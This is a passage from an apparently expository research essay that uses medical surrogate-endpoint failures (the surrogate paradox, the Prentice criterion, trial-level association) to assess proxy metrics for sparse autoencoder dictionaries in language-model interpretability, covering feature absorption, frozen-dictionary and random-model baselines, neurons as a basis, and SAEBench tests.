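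The opposite mistake, rejecting a treatment that works, can happen when the treatment acts by a path that bypasses the marker. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their white blood cells kill bacteria poorly. Interferon reduced these infections by 70% in a trial but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing. The trial's designers had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint to keep the trial short and small, which would probably have led them to reject the drug.

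Finally, the treatment may affect the patient in ways unrelated to the disease. Fleming and Powers attribute the deaths in CAST to such effects. In a more recent case, adding torcetrapib to a statin lowered "bad" cholesterol further and substantially raised the "good" kind, but investigators stopped the trial early because more patients taking torcetrapib died. The drug may have killed people by raising their blood pressure. Cholesterol's good record as a surrogate for statins did not extend to torcetrapib.

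Even a marker on the causal path to an outcome can mislead if nobody knows how large or how early a change must be to affect that outcome. Ninety minutes after treatment for a heart attack, the clot-dissolving drug reteplase had restored good blood flow in 60% of patients, compared with 45% for alteplase. In a later trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase and 7.22% of those on alteplase died within 30 days, so the better blood flow brought no visible survival benefit. Researchers who re-examined the first trial found that at 30 minutes alteplase had restored good flow in more patients than reteplase, 39% compared with 27%.

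The diagrams are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. The missing arrow is easy to draw once a trial has gone wrong. Researchers would need to know all the important paths of the disease and all the effects of the drug to rule out every such arrow beforehand, and Fleming and Powers think this is rarely possible.

### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment improves the marker and a better marker is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*.

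An invented drug for extra heartbeats shows how it can happen. Without the drug, half of all patients have frequent extra beats, and 6% of them die within a year. Of the other half, 2% die. The drug cuts the group with frequent beats from half of the patients to a tenth, but it also adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death. For 1,000 patients in each arm, the results are:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
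|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 30 (6%) | 10 (10%) |
| Patients without frequent extra beats | 500 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (2%) | 54 (6%) |
| All deaths | 40 (4%) | 64 (6.4%) |

A researcher who sees only the heart tracings would apply the old death rates to the new groups. With a tenth of the patients at 6% and nine tenths at 2%, the predicted death rate is 2.4%. The drug therefore appears to prevent 16 deaths per thousand patients, when it actually causes 24.

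The marker still predicts death in both arms, where patients with frequent extra beats are 4 percentage points more likely to die than those without. A doctor should therefore still use extra beats to judge which patients on the drug are in most danger. But a patient whose extra beats the drug has suppressed has a 6% risk of death, the same as an untreated patient with frequent extra beats.

The tracings also don't measure the size of the added risk. If the drug added 1 percentage point of risk instead of 4, the tracings would be the same, but 3.4% of patients would die and the drug would save lives. The drug does net harm if the added risk exceeds 1.6 points, and finding out whether it does requires counting deaths.

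The Normal Hematocrit Trial is close to a real example of this. Its 1,233 patients had kidney failure, which causes anaemia, and took either a standard or a high dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates the body to make red blood cells. The marker was hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Across all patients, the risk of death was about 30% lower for each 10-point rise in hematocrit, according to Fleming and Powers, and the pattern held within each dose group. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly by causing blood clots.

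### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate: a test of whether the treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He derived conditions for checking this. Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient gets, $S$ the marker and $T$ the final outcome. The treatment must affect both $S$ and $T$, and $S$ must predict $T$. The most important condition, which people usually call the Prentice criterion, is

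$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of each outcome for a patient whose marker reading and treatment we know. The right-hand side is the probability if we know only the marker reading. If the two are equal, then once we know the marker reading, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. The invented drug fails this test because, among patients without frequent extra beats, 2% of those who didn't take the drug die, compared with 6% of those who did.

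This condition is hard to meet because the treatment must have no side effects that matter to the outcome and no benefits that bypass the marker. It also applies to only one treatment at a time.

It is also nearly impossible to confirm. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) analyze a trial of interferon in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The drug was harmful. After a year, 54% of the people on it had lost at least three lines on the eye chart, compared with 38% on placebo. The paper examines whether the loss of two lines at six months could have served as a substitute for this outcome. People with the early loss had about 19 times the odds of the later loss. After adjustment for the early loss, the drug's remaining effect was not statistically significant, so the marker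 seems to pass.

But in a trial this small, the remaining effect could be large and still not be statistically significant. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore also estimate the share of the drug's effect that disappears when they adjust for the marker, a measure that Freedman and co-workers had proposed. The estimate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from −30% to 435%, so the data fit anything from none of the effect to far more than all of it. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 22% and 75%, and the marker would clearly fail. Estimating this share well requires a very precise measurement of the drug's effect on the final outcome, and researchers who have that no longer need a surrogate.

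Even if researchers could confirm the Prentice criterion, it would support an inference in only one direction, as Berger (2004) showed in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*. If the outcome depends on treatment only through the marker, a treatment that changes the outcome must have changed the marker. In trials, researchers need to infer a change in the outcome from a change in the marker, and the criterion alone doesn't guarantee that inference.

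Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the gap with an artificial case. Suppose a marker has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have a bad outcome, whether or not they take the drug. Without the drug, 10%, 60% and 30% of patients are at these levels. With it, 30%, 20% and 50% are. The drug changes the marker, and the Prentice criterion holds exactly, but 56% of patients have a bad outcome in both arms. The drug moves some patients from the middle level to the best one and others to the worst, and the two shifts cancel out.

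Another objection is that the criterion compares treated and untreated patients who have the same marker reading but may differ in other ways. In the invented trial, patients who still have frequent beats on the drug have beats that are unusually resistant to it, while many untreated patients with frequent beats would have responded. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that comparing patients after the fact differs from setting the marker by experiment, because other causes may affect both the marker and the outcome.

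*On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* rejects the criterion altogether. Other researchers had used it to calculate that a breast cancer trial would yield nearly three times as much information about deaths if it measured predictors of death instead of deaths. The paper accepts the arithmetic but considers the strategy flawed, because leaving out the deaths can seem to add information only if one already assumes that the predictors miss nothing.

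### Even a perfect correlation is not enough

A marker can fail as a surrogate even when it predicts the outcome perfectly within each arm of a trial. Baker and Kramer illustrate this in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) with a hypothetical trial. On a plot of outcome against marker, the patients in each arm lie exactly on a straight line, but the two arms can have different lines.

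For example, suppose the outcome is a damage score that is twice the marker in untreated patients and three times the marker in treated ones. If the treatment lowers the average marker from 10 to 8, average damage rises from 20 to 24, even though the correlation between marker and damage is 1 in each arm. Researchers could infer the treatment's effect on damage from the marker if the relationship between the two were the same in both arms, as the Prentice criterion requires. They could also do so if they knew both relationships in advance, but they can't know the relationship for a new treatment without measuring the outcome.

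Lines can differ in this way when a marker counts together things that are not equally dangerous. Aspirin reduces the number of adenomas, the growths from which most bowel cancers develop, but only some adenomas turn into cancer. If aspirin mostly prevented the harmless ones, a count of adenomas would exaggerate its benefit. Baker and Kramer point to a trial of finasteride in which fewer men on the drug got prostate cancer, but a larger share of the cancers were high-grade. The trial did not establish that more men died as a result, and the number of cancers alone could not have shown whether they did.

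### What would rule the paradox out?

Several statisticians have worked out conditions under which the paradox cannot occur. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a compact set, taken from work by Parast and co-workers. If higher values of the marker and outcome are better, three things together are sufficient:

1. In each arm, patients with a higher marker tend to have a better outcome.
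2. The treatment shifts the marker upwards, or at least never downwards, across its whole range.
3. Among patients with the same marker reading, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

If the invented drug changed only the heartbeats and left the death rate in each group the same, deaths would fall from 4% to 2.4%. The first two conditions ensure that this change can't do harm. But the drug also changes the death rate in each group. The last condition requires that this second change do no harm either, but here it raises deaths from 2.4% to 6.4%. Checking that condition for a new drug requires counting deaths among people taking it.

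*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts three questions from VanderWeele that a researcher can ask before relying on a marker. Might the treatment harm patients directly, without acting through the marker? Might another factor explain the association between the marker and the outcome? Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those in whom the marker affects the outcome?

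The last question covers cases where the patients whose marker improves are not the ones it harms. Suppose extra beats are harmless in 80 patients out of 100 and deadly in the other 20, and a drug suppresses them in the 80 but provokes them in the 20. On average the drug reduces extra beats, and on average extra beats cause deaths, yet the drug kills people even if it acts only through extra beats. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that the paradox remains possible even when both average effects are causal, and proposes conditions that researchers can test on observed data. VanderWeele's questions rely on judgement, and the doctors who prescribed flecainide would probably have answered "probably not" to all of them.

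### Individual-level and trial-level association

Because knowledge of mechanisms is incomplete, most validation now relies on past trials. The usual approach, which Buyse, Molenberghs and co-workers published in 2000, distinguishes two kinds of association. Individual-level association is how well a patient's marker predicts that patient's outcome. Trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome across trials.

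For measurements such as blood pressure, the model for patient $j$ in trial $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = \mu_i + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \nu_i + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \eta_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on the marker in that trial and $\beta_i$ its effect on the outcome, while $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ are the averages without treatment. The terms $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and $\eta_{ij}$ are how far the patient lies from the average of their own arm. The correlation between them measures the individual-level association. For the trial-level association, researchers plot each trial as a single point, with $\alpha_i$ on one axis and $\beta_i$ on the other, and fit a line. The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line accounts for:

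$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\beta_i - \hat\beta_i)^2}{\sum_i (\beta_i - \bar\beta)^2}$$

where $\hat\beta_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar\beta$ the average effect. It has the same form as explained variance for a dictionary. Fuller versions also correct for the fact that each trial measures its own effects with error.

Suppose that in three trials, drugs improved a marker by 10, 20 and 30 points and prevented 1, 3 and 2 deaths per hundred patients. The best-fitting line predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5 deaths prevented. Its squared errors add up to 1.5, compared with 2 if we always guess the average of 2 deaths prevented, so $R^2$ is $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$. The effect on the marker therefore only weakly predicts how many deaths the next drug will prevent.

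A marker can predict patients' outcomes without predicting how a treatment will change them. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give an example from breast cancer. Some women who receive drugs before surgery are found to have no cancer left when they have the operation, which doctors call a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for relapse and similar events, meaning that these happened at less than half the rate seen in other women in the trials. But the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so how much a treatment increased complete responses barely predicted how much it delayed relapse.

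This is partly because women with less dangerous cancers tend both to respond and to live longer, whatever the treatment. Treatments may also affect survival directly. Another possible reason is that doctors give more aggressive treatment after surgery to women who still had cancer at the time of the operation. More patients on the weaker drug then get this extra treatment, which can close the gap in survival. The trial-level association can then vanish even if the marker is on the causal path.

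Some researchers fairly objected that the 12 trials were too few and too varied. They also argued that the strong association between complete response and outcome in individual patients should be enough, but that association can't replace trial-level evidence, even when the trial-level evidence is weak. The FDA classifies complete response as a "reasonably likely" surrogate, not a validated one.

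A related marker, disease-free survival, does much better. It measures the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. For women taking drugs against HER2-positive breast cancer after surgery, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.85 between disease-free survival and overall survival. They calculated this from eight trials with 21,480 patients, after leaving out one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of such patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could halve the wait for a trial's result.

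A high $R^2$ can also depend heavily on a single trial. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) found a correlation of 0.99 between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival across ten trials in advanced disease. Removing one 150-patient trial with extreme results lowered the correlation to 0.74, or an $R^2$ of about 0.55. The researchers found no fault with that trial and kept it in. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an $R^2$ of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest in their 2022 article that better treatments after progression have weakened the link, but the early figure may also have been too high. Progression-free survival seems less reliable as a marker in advanced colorectal cancer than the Institute for Progress implies when it calls it highly predictive.

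The treatments also have to differ in how well they work. If every drug in the collection does nothing, the plot shows no trend, even for a good marker. The 2008 analysis recommends pooling treatments of different strengths for this reason. But pooling drugs that work in different ways may hide that the marker works for some and not others. When analysts validated blood pressure, they checked each class of drug separately, which required data from about 500,000 patients. Effects on blood pressure predicted effects on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly.

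Few markers have this kind of evidence. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed studies of that marker and found 47 that declared it valid. Only 24 reported a trial-level $R^2$ of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no numerical argument. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that the health agencies that decide which treatments to pay for commonly now rank trial-level association as the best evidence, above individual-level association and biological plausibility.

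### The same terms for dictionaries

The medical terms can be carried over to sparse autoencoders as follows:

| In medicine | For dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change in how researchers train the dictionary, such as a new penalty or encoder |
| Surrogate endpoint | A proxy score, such as explained variance or the automated interpretability score |
| Final outcome | Usefulness on a downstream task |
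| Patient | A latent |
| Trial | A comparison of dictionaries trained with and without the change |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the latents in an ordinary dictionary have high automated interpretability scores. Of the high-scoring latents, 30% are good for steering, compared with 10% of the low-scoring ones, so 20% are good overall. A new training penalty raises the share of high-scoring latents to 80%. At the old success rates, 26% of all latents would now be good for steering, but the penalty also halves each group's rate, to 15% and 5%, so only 13% are. A high score is still a good reason to pick one latent over another within either dictionary, but someone who uses the scores to choose between the training methods will pick the worse one for steering.

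For sparse dictionaries, the Prentice criterion would require that latents with the same score be equally useful no matter which method produced them. This test only works for scores that each latent has, such as the automated interpretability score. Explained variance is measured for a whole dictionary, so it has no individual-level association with the usefulness of latents, and evidence for it as a surrogate has to come from comparing dictionaries.

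Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same activations by different methods is like running a small trial, and a study that tests many such dictionaries on the same task can estimate the trial-level association. The study has to keep the language model fixed, or at least compare dictionaries within each model. Otherwise, if one model is easier both to reconstruct and to steer, its dictionaries will have better reconstruction scores and be more useful for steering, so scores and usefulness will correlate even if no change in training improved either.

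## Can a dictionary score well without finding the model's features?

A large enough dictionary can get perfect scores for sparsity and reconstruction without finding a single feature, as with the lookup table that Gao and colleagues describe. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a score that would catch this. Instead of counting active latents, it counts the bits it takes to write down which latents are active and how strongly. Picking one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits and recording its strength takes another 7, so a token costs about

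$$L_0 \times (7 + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, a sparse autoencoder needs 1,405 bits per token, while writing out the 768 entries of the raw activation takes 5,376. A lookup table with a latent for every possible text needs 13,993. Only one of its latents is active at a time, but there are so many that it takes thousands of bits to say which.

Nobody trains a dictionary like this. But dictionaries of ordinary size can also become sparser by getting worse.

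### Feature absorption

Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S, active on 10% of tokens, and another for the word "short", active on 1%. Whenever the "short" feature is active, the "starts with S" feature is too, because "short" starts with S. A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature uses an average of 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 active latents per token on these two features.

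The dictionary could instead give the "short" latent a direction that combines both features, and leave the "starts with S" latent off whenever the word is "short". The reconstruction stays the same, and the sparsity penalty falls to 0.10 because the "starts with S" latent is now active on 9% of tokens and the "short" latent on 1%. But the "starts with S" latent misses a tenth of the words that start with S.

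The usual training penalty, the sum of the latents' activations, also favors this. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, two separate latents add 2 to the penalty on the word "short", while a single latent pointing along the diagonal between the two directions adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss when one feature occurs only with another.

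They also produced the effect deliberately by training an autoencoder with four latents on synthetic activations containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present, and the latent for the more specific feature took on the general feature's direction as well. The autoencoder still recovered the two features that stayed independent.

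In one dictionary for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, a latent looks like a good detector of words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the "starts with S" part of its direction was removed, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

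Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for two other models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place.

In less sparse dictionaries, which have a higher L0, the first-letter latents missed fewer words but fired on more of the wrong ones. They were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Whether a lower L0 is a good sign therefore depends on the starting point. Lowering L0 from 200 to 50 probably improves these latents, while lowering it from 25 to 10 probably makes them worse.

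The automated interpretability score is unlikely to reveal the problem. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the judge predicts whether a latent fires anywhere in a passage. Almost any passage that contains "short" also contains other words that start with S, so a judge given the description "words starting with S" predicts correctly even though the latent skips "short".

A drug's side effect is sometimes separate from its effect on the marker. Torcetrapib may have killed people by raising their blood pressure, and a chemist could in principle look for a similar drug that improves cholesterol without raising blood pressure. The harm from absorption can't be separated from the gain in the metric, because the 0.01 saved comes entirely from cases that the general latent now misses. If the leading explanation of the deaths in CAST is right, that trial is a closer match to absorption,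 because flecainide suppressed extra beats and caused fatal rhythms in the same way, by slowing the heart's electrical signal.

How much absorption matters depends on the task. A latent used to detect deception must fire whenever deception is present, and missing a tenth of cases without warning could be serious. A probe that uses several latents can recover the missed cases by including the "short" latent as well, but the researcher has to find every latent that has absorbed part of the concept.

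### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct L0, which nobody knows for a real model. To check whether an autoencoder had found a feature, they looked up the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

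In the easier version of the test, all features were equally common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every token, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the harder version, the most common features could be up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four types of dictionary reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. With frequencies spread this way, the most common tenth of the features account for about 63% of all feature activations, so a dictionary can reproduce most of the variation while missing 90% of the features.

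Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a language model's prediction loss might likewise rise only slightly even if a dictionary captured just a tenth of the model's features. High explained variance is weak evidence that a dictionary contains a feature for something the model rarely does.

Rarity doesn't explain the failures in the easier version, where no feature was rare. With so many directions in so few dimensions, an autoencoder can approximate an activation with many different sets of latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer such alternatives. Its success shows that a sparse autoencoder can find the true features in at least some conditions. TopK also recovered features best when Korznikov and colleagues ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features.

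Theory also gives a reason for optimism. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) builds on proofs that only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity can exactly describe data that are varied enough. It adds that no exact dictionary can be sparser than the true one, and that a smaller exact dictionary must be at least twice as dense. So a dictionary that was both exact and sparse enough would have to contain the true features.

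But an explained variance of 0.71 is far from exact. The requirement that the data be varied must also rule out cases like "short", where absorption produces an exact dictionary that is sparser than the true one. Researchers can check some of the theory's predictions on real models, such as the prediction that features found by small dictionaries will also appear in larger ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

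Researchers can't count recovered features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with deliberately crippled ones. If good scores require learning the model's features, a dictionary with random parts should score much worse. They tried three ways of crippling a dictionary:

- **Frozen Decoder:** each latent's direction is random and never changes, and only the encoder learns.
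- **Frozen Encoder:** what each latent responds to is random, apart from its threshold, and the decoder learns the directions.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. The best crippled dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing.

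No single dictionary with random parts achieved all of these scores. The probing result comes from a Frozen Decoder and the editing result from a Soft-Frozen Decoder. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK dictionaries at an L0 of 160. "Uniform" means the random parts could point in any direction with equal probability, and "matched" means they followed the spread of the model's real activations.

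| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder, matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen Encoder, matched | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so the matched Frozen Decoder has most of the trained dictionary's advantage over chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck, and the best one is used for the test. When the probe could use five latents, the gap grew slightly, with the Frozen Decoder scoring 0.80 and the trained dictionary 0.85.

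An edit that changes nothing gets a causal editing score of 0.5, the average of 0 for making the intended change and 1 for leaving everything else alone. One of the frozen dictionaries for Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, had an explained variance of 0.000 and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. On that model and on a later layer of Gemma, even the trained dictionaries barely exceed 0.5, so similar scores there mostly mean that neither dictionary can edit facts. At layer 12, the Frozen Decoders also do almost nothing. Only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained dictionary at editing.

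The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also the least random of the three. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction would essentially never start within the permitted cosine similarity of 0.8 to any given feature, but this doesn't rule out useful partial alignment, and the encoder's training is unconstrained.

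However, raising the required similarity to 0.95, which limits that alignment to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Ordinary training may not move the directions very far either. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most directions were still close to their random starting points.

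Across two models, two architectures and five kinds of frozen dictionary, the trained dictionary was significantly better than the frozen one in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons. But someone who saw a probing score of 0.69 or an interpretability score of 0.87 on its own would probably have mistaken it for evidence that the dictionary had learned the model's features.

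Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success with artificial features was a product of the simplified setup. They may be right, but this result can't establish that. If a dictionary can score well on these tests without finding the features, then a trained TopK dictionary that only scores about the same as its frozen versions may still have found them.

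The experiment also doesn't settle whether the scores can rank dictionaries. Across the six in the table, explained variance has a rank correlation of 0.71 with probing and 0.77 with editing, which would be quite good for a surrogate. But six dictionaries are very few, and five of them were deliberately impaired, so they differ far more than the ones researchers normally choose between.

### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

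Another way to test the scores is to randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 32 on the activations of the trained model and three random versions of it. The first was the model before any training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers of a similar size. The third also had random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

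They also needed a case in which the scores ought to fail, so they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, giving the same word a different vector each time it appeared.

For each dictionary, the judge tested the descriptions of 100 latents. It was given passages with some tokens highlighted and, using each description, had to decide whether the latent fired on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random models' explained variance was also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

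In the smallest models, however, the random versions had clearly lower interpretability scores, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer transformer. Loss recovered can't be compared, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without the dictionary. In random models, latents at every depth tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. In trained models, they fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Someone could have used this spread to tell trained models from random ones when the average interpretability score was no help.

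An obvious reply is that a random model isn't empty. Language itself is sparse, since any given word or topic appears in only a small share of text. If a token's embedding $x$ is a sum of a few features, then multiplying it by a random matrix of weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_{j} a_j \,(W f_j)$$

The directions are new, but the strengths $a_j$ are the same, so most of them are still zero. Real transformers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such a step made word vectors look even sparser. So a latent that fires on one word in a random transformer may correctly describe something in the transformer's activations.

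I think this reply is consistent with the result. Heap and colleagues present the result as a limit of the scores, not as proof that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models.

The scores measure how clearly a latent responds to something in the text, and a latent can respond clearly even if the model has learned nothing. Similarly, 37% of patients on placebo in the pilot study for CAST counted as responders, so a drug's response rate was informative only in comparison with that figure. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomised model as the same kind of baseline.

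### How do plain neurons compare?

The model's own neurons are another natural baseline. Arora and colleagues found that they are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and several studies from November 2026 also support using neurons as a baseline.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That left 320 active neurons per layer. Most published dictionaries have an L0 of 20 to 200, but the two counts aren't directly comparable, because a dictionary usually replaces activations at one layer, while this test removed neurons throughout the model.

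The result may also understate how many neurons are needed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the test excluded one expert that is always on, and that counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%. The same post reports tests of 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, which is a lot for a person to examine.

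Neurons also do well on descriptions. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge given a written description could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Given the results with random transformers, such a score is weak evidence by itself. A more demanding test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. A description can pass this test only if it captures activity that the model uses.

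In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In Part 2, they find that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also find that steering models with neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

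Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model, so a dictionary's sparsity penalty can't have distorted them. But a neuron may not cover a whole concept. One that seems to respond to words starting with S could fail to respond to "short", so researchers would have to check neurons for such gaps, as they do with latents.

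## Do dictionaries with better sparsity and reconstruction do better on other tests?

Gao and colleagues warned in 2024 that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was not the goal, and they also tested their dictionaries in other ways. In one test, they measured how well the best single latent predicted each of 61 yes-or-no labels, such as whether a text was positive in tone. In another, they tried to use short patterns of tokens to explain when latents fire.

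In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries with more latents generally did better on all their tests. With a higher L0, single latents predicted the labels better, but token patterns explained the latents less well. These trends did not hold in GPT-2 at an L0 of 512, which is close to the 768 entries in its activations. Choosing the best L0 therefore required deciding which test mattered most. Gao and colleagues also called their labelling test quite noisy, and noise has been a problem in later comparisons too.

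### The tests in SAEBench

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries with seven architectures, roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Most of their conclusions come from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, though they also tested the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained all the dictionaries for a given model on the same text in the same order, so differences in scores should come from architecture, size or sparsity.

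Each dictionary gets eight scores: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, causal editing with RAVEL, unlearning, and two that measure whether a few latents hold all of a concept and nothing else.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They find the latents most closely tied to gender, set them to zero, and test the probe on a balanced mix of men and women in both jobs. If those latents hold the gender information and little about profession, the probe should improve. The score is

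$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe that learned profession directly. If the removal raises accuracy from 60% to 74% and the directly trained probe reaches 95%, the score is 14/35 = 0.4.

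Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. Researchers train a separate probe for each of several professions, remove the latents that matter most to one probe, and measure the change in every probe's accuracy. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 3 on average, the score is 0.17.

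In both tests, the researcher chooses how many latents to remove. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for removing 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

These tests are closer to real uses than explained variance is, but most are still proxies. Someone might want to remove a gender bias from a classifier, but they would have no reason to make a probe for dentists less accurate except as a test.

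### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries are the clearest case in which reconstruction and the other tests give conflicting results. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed them to reduce absorption and related problems (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

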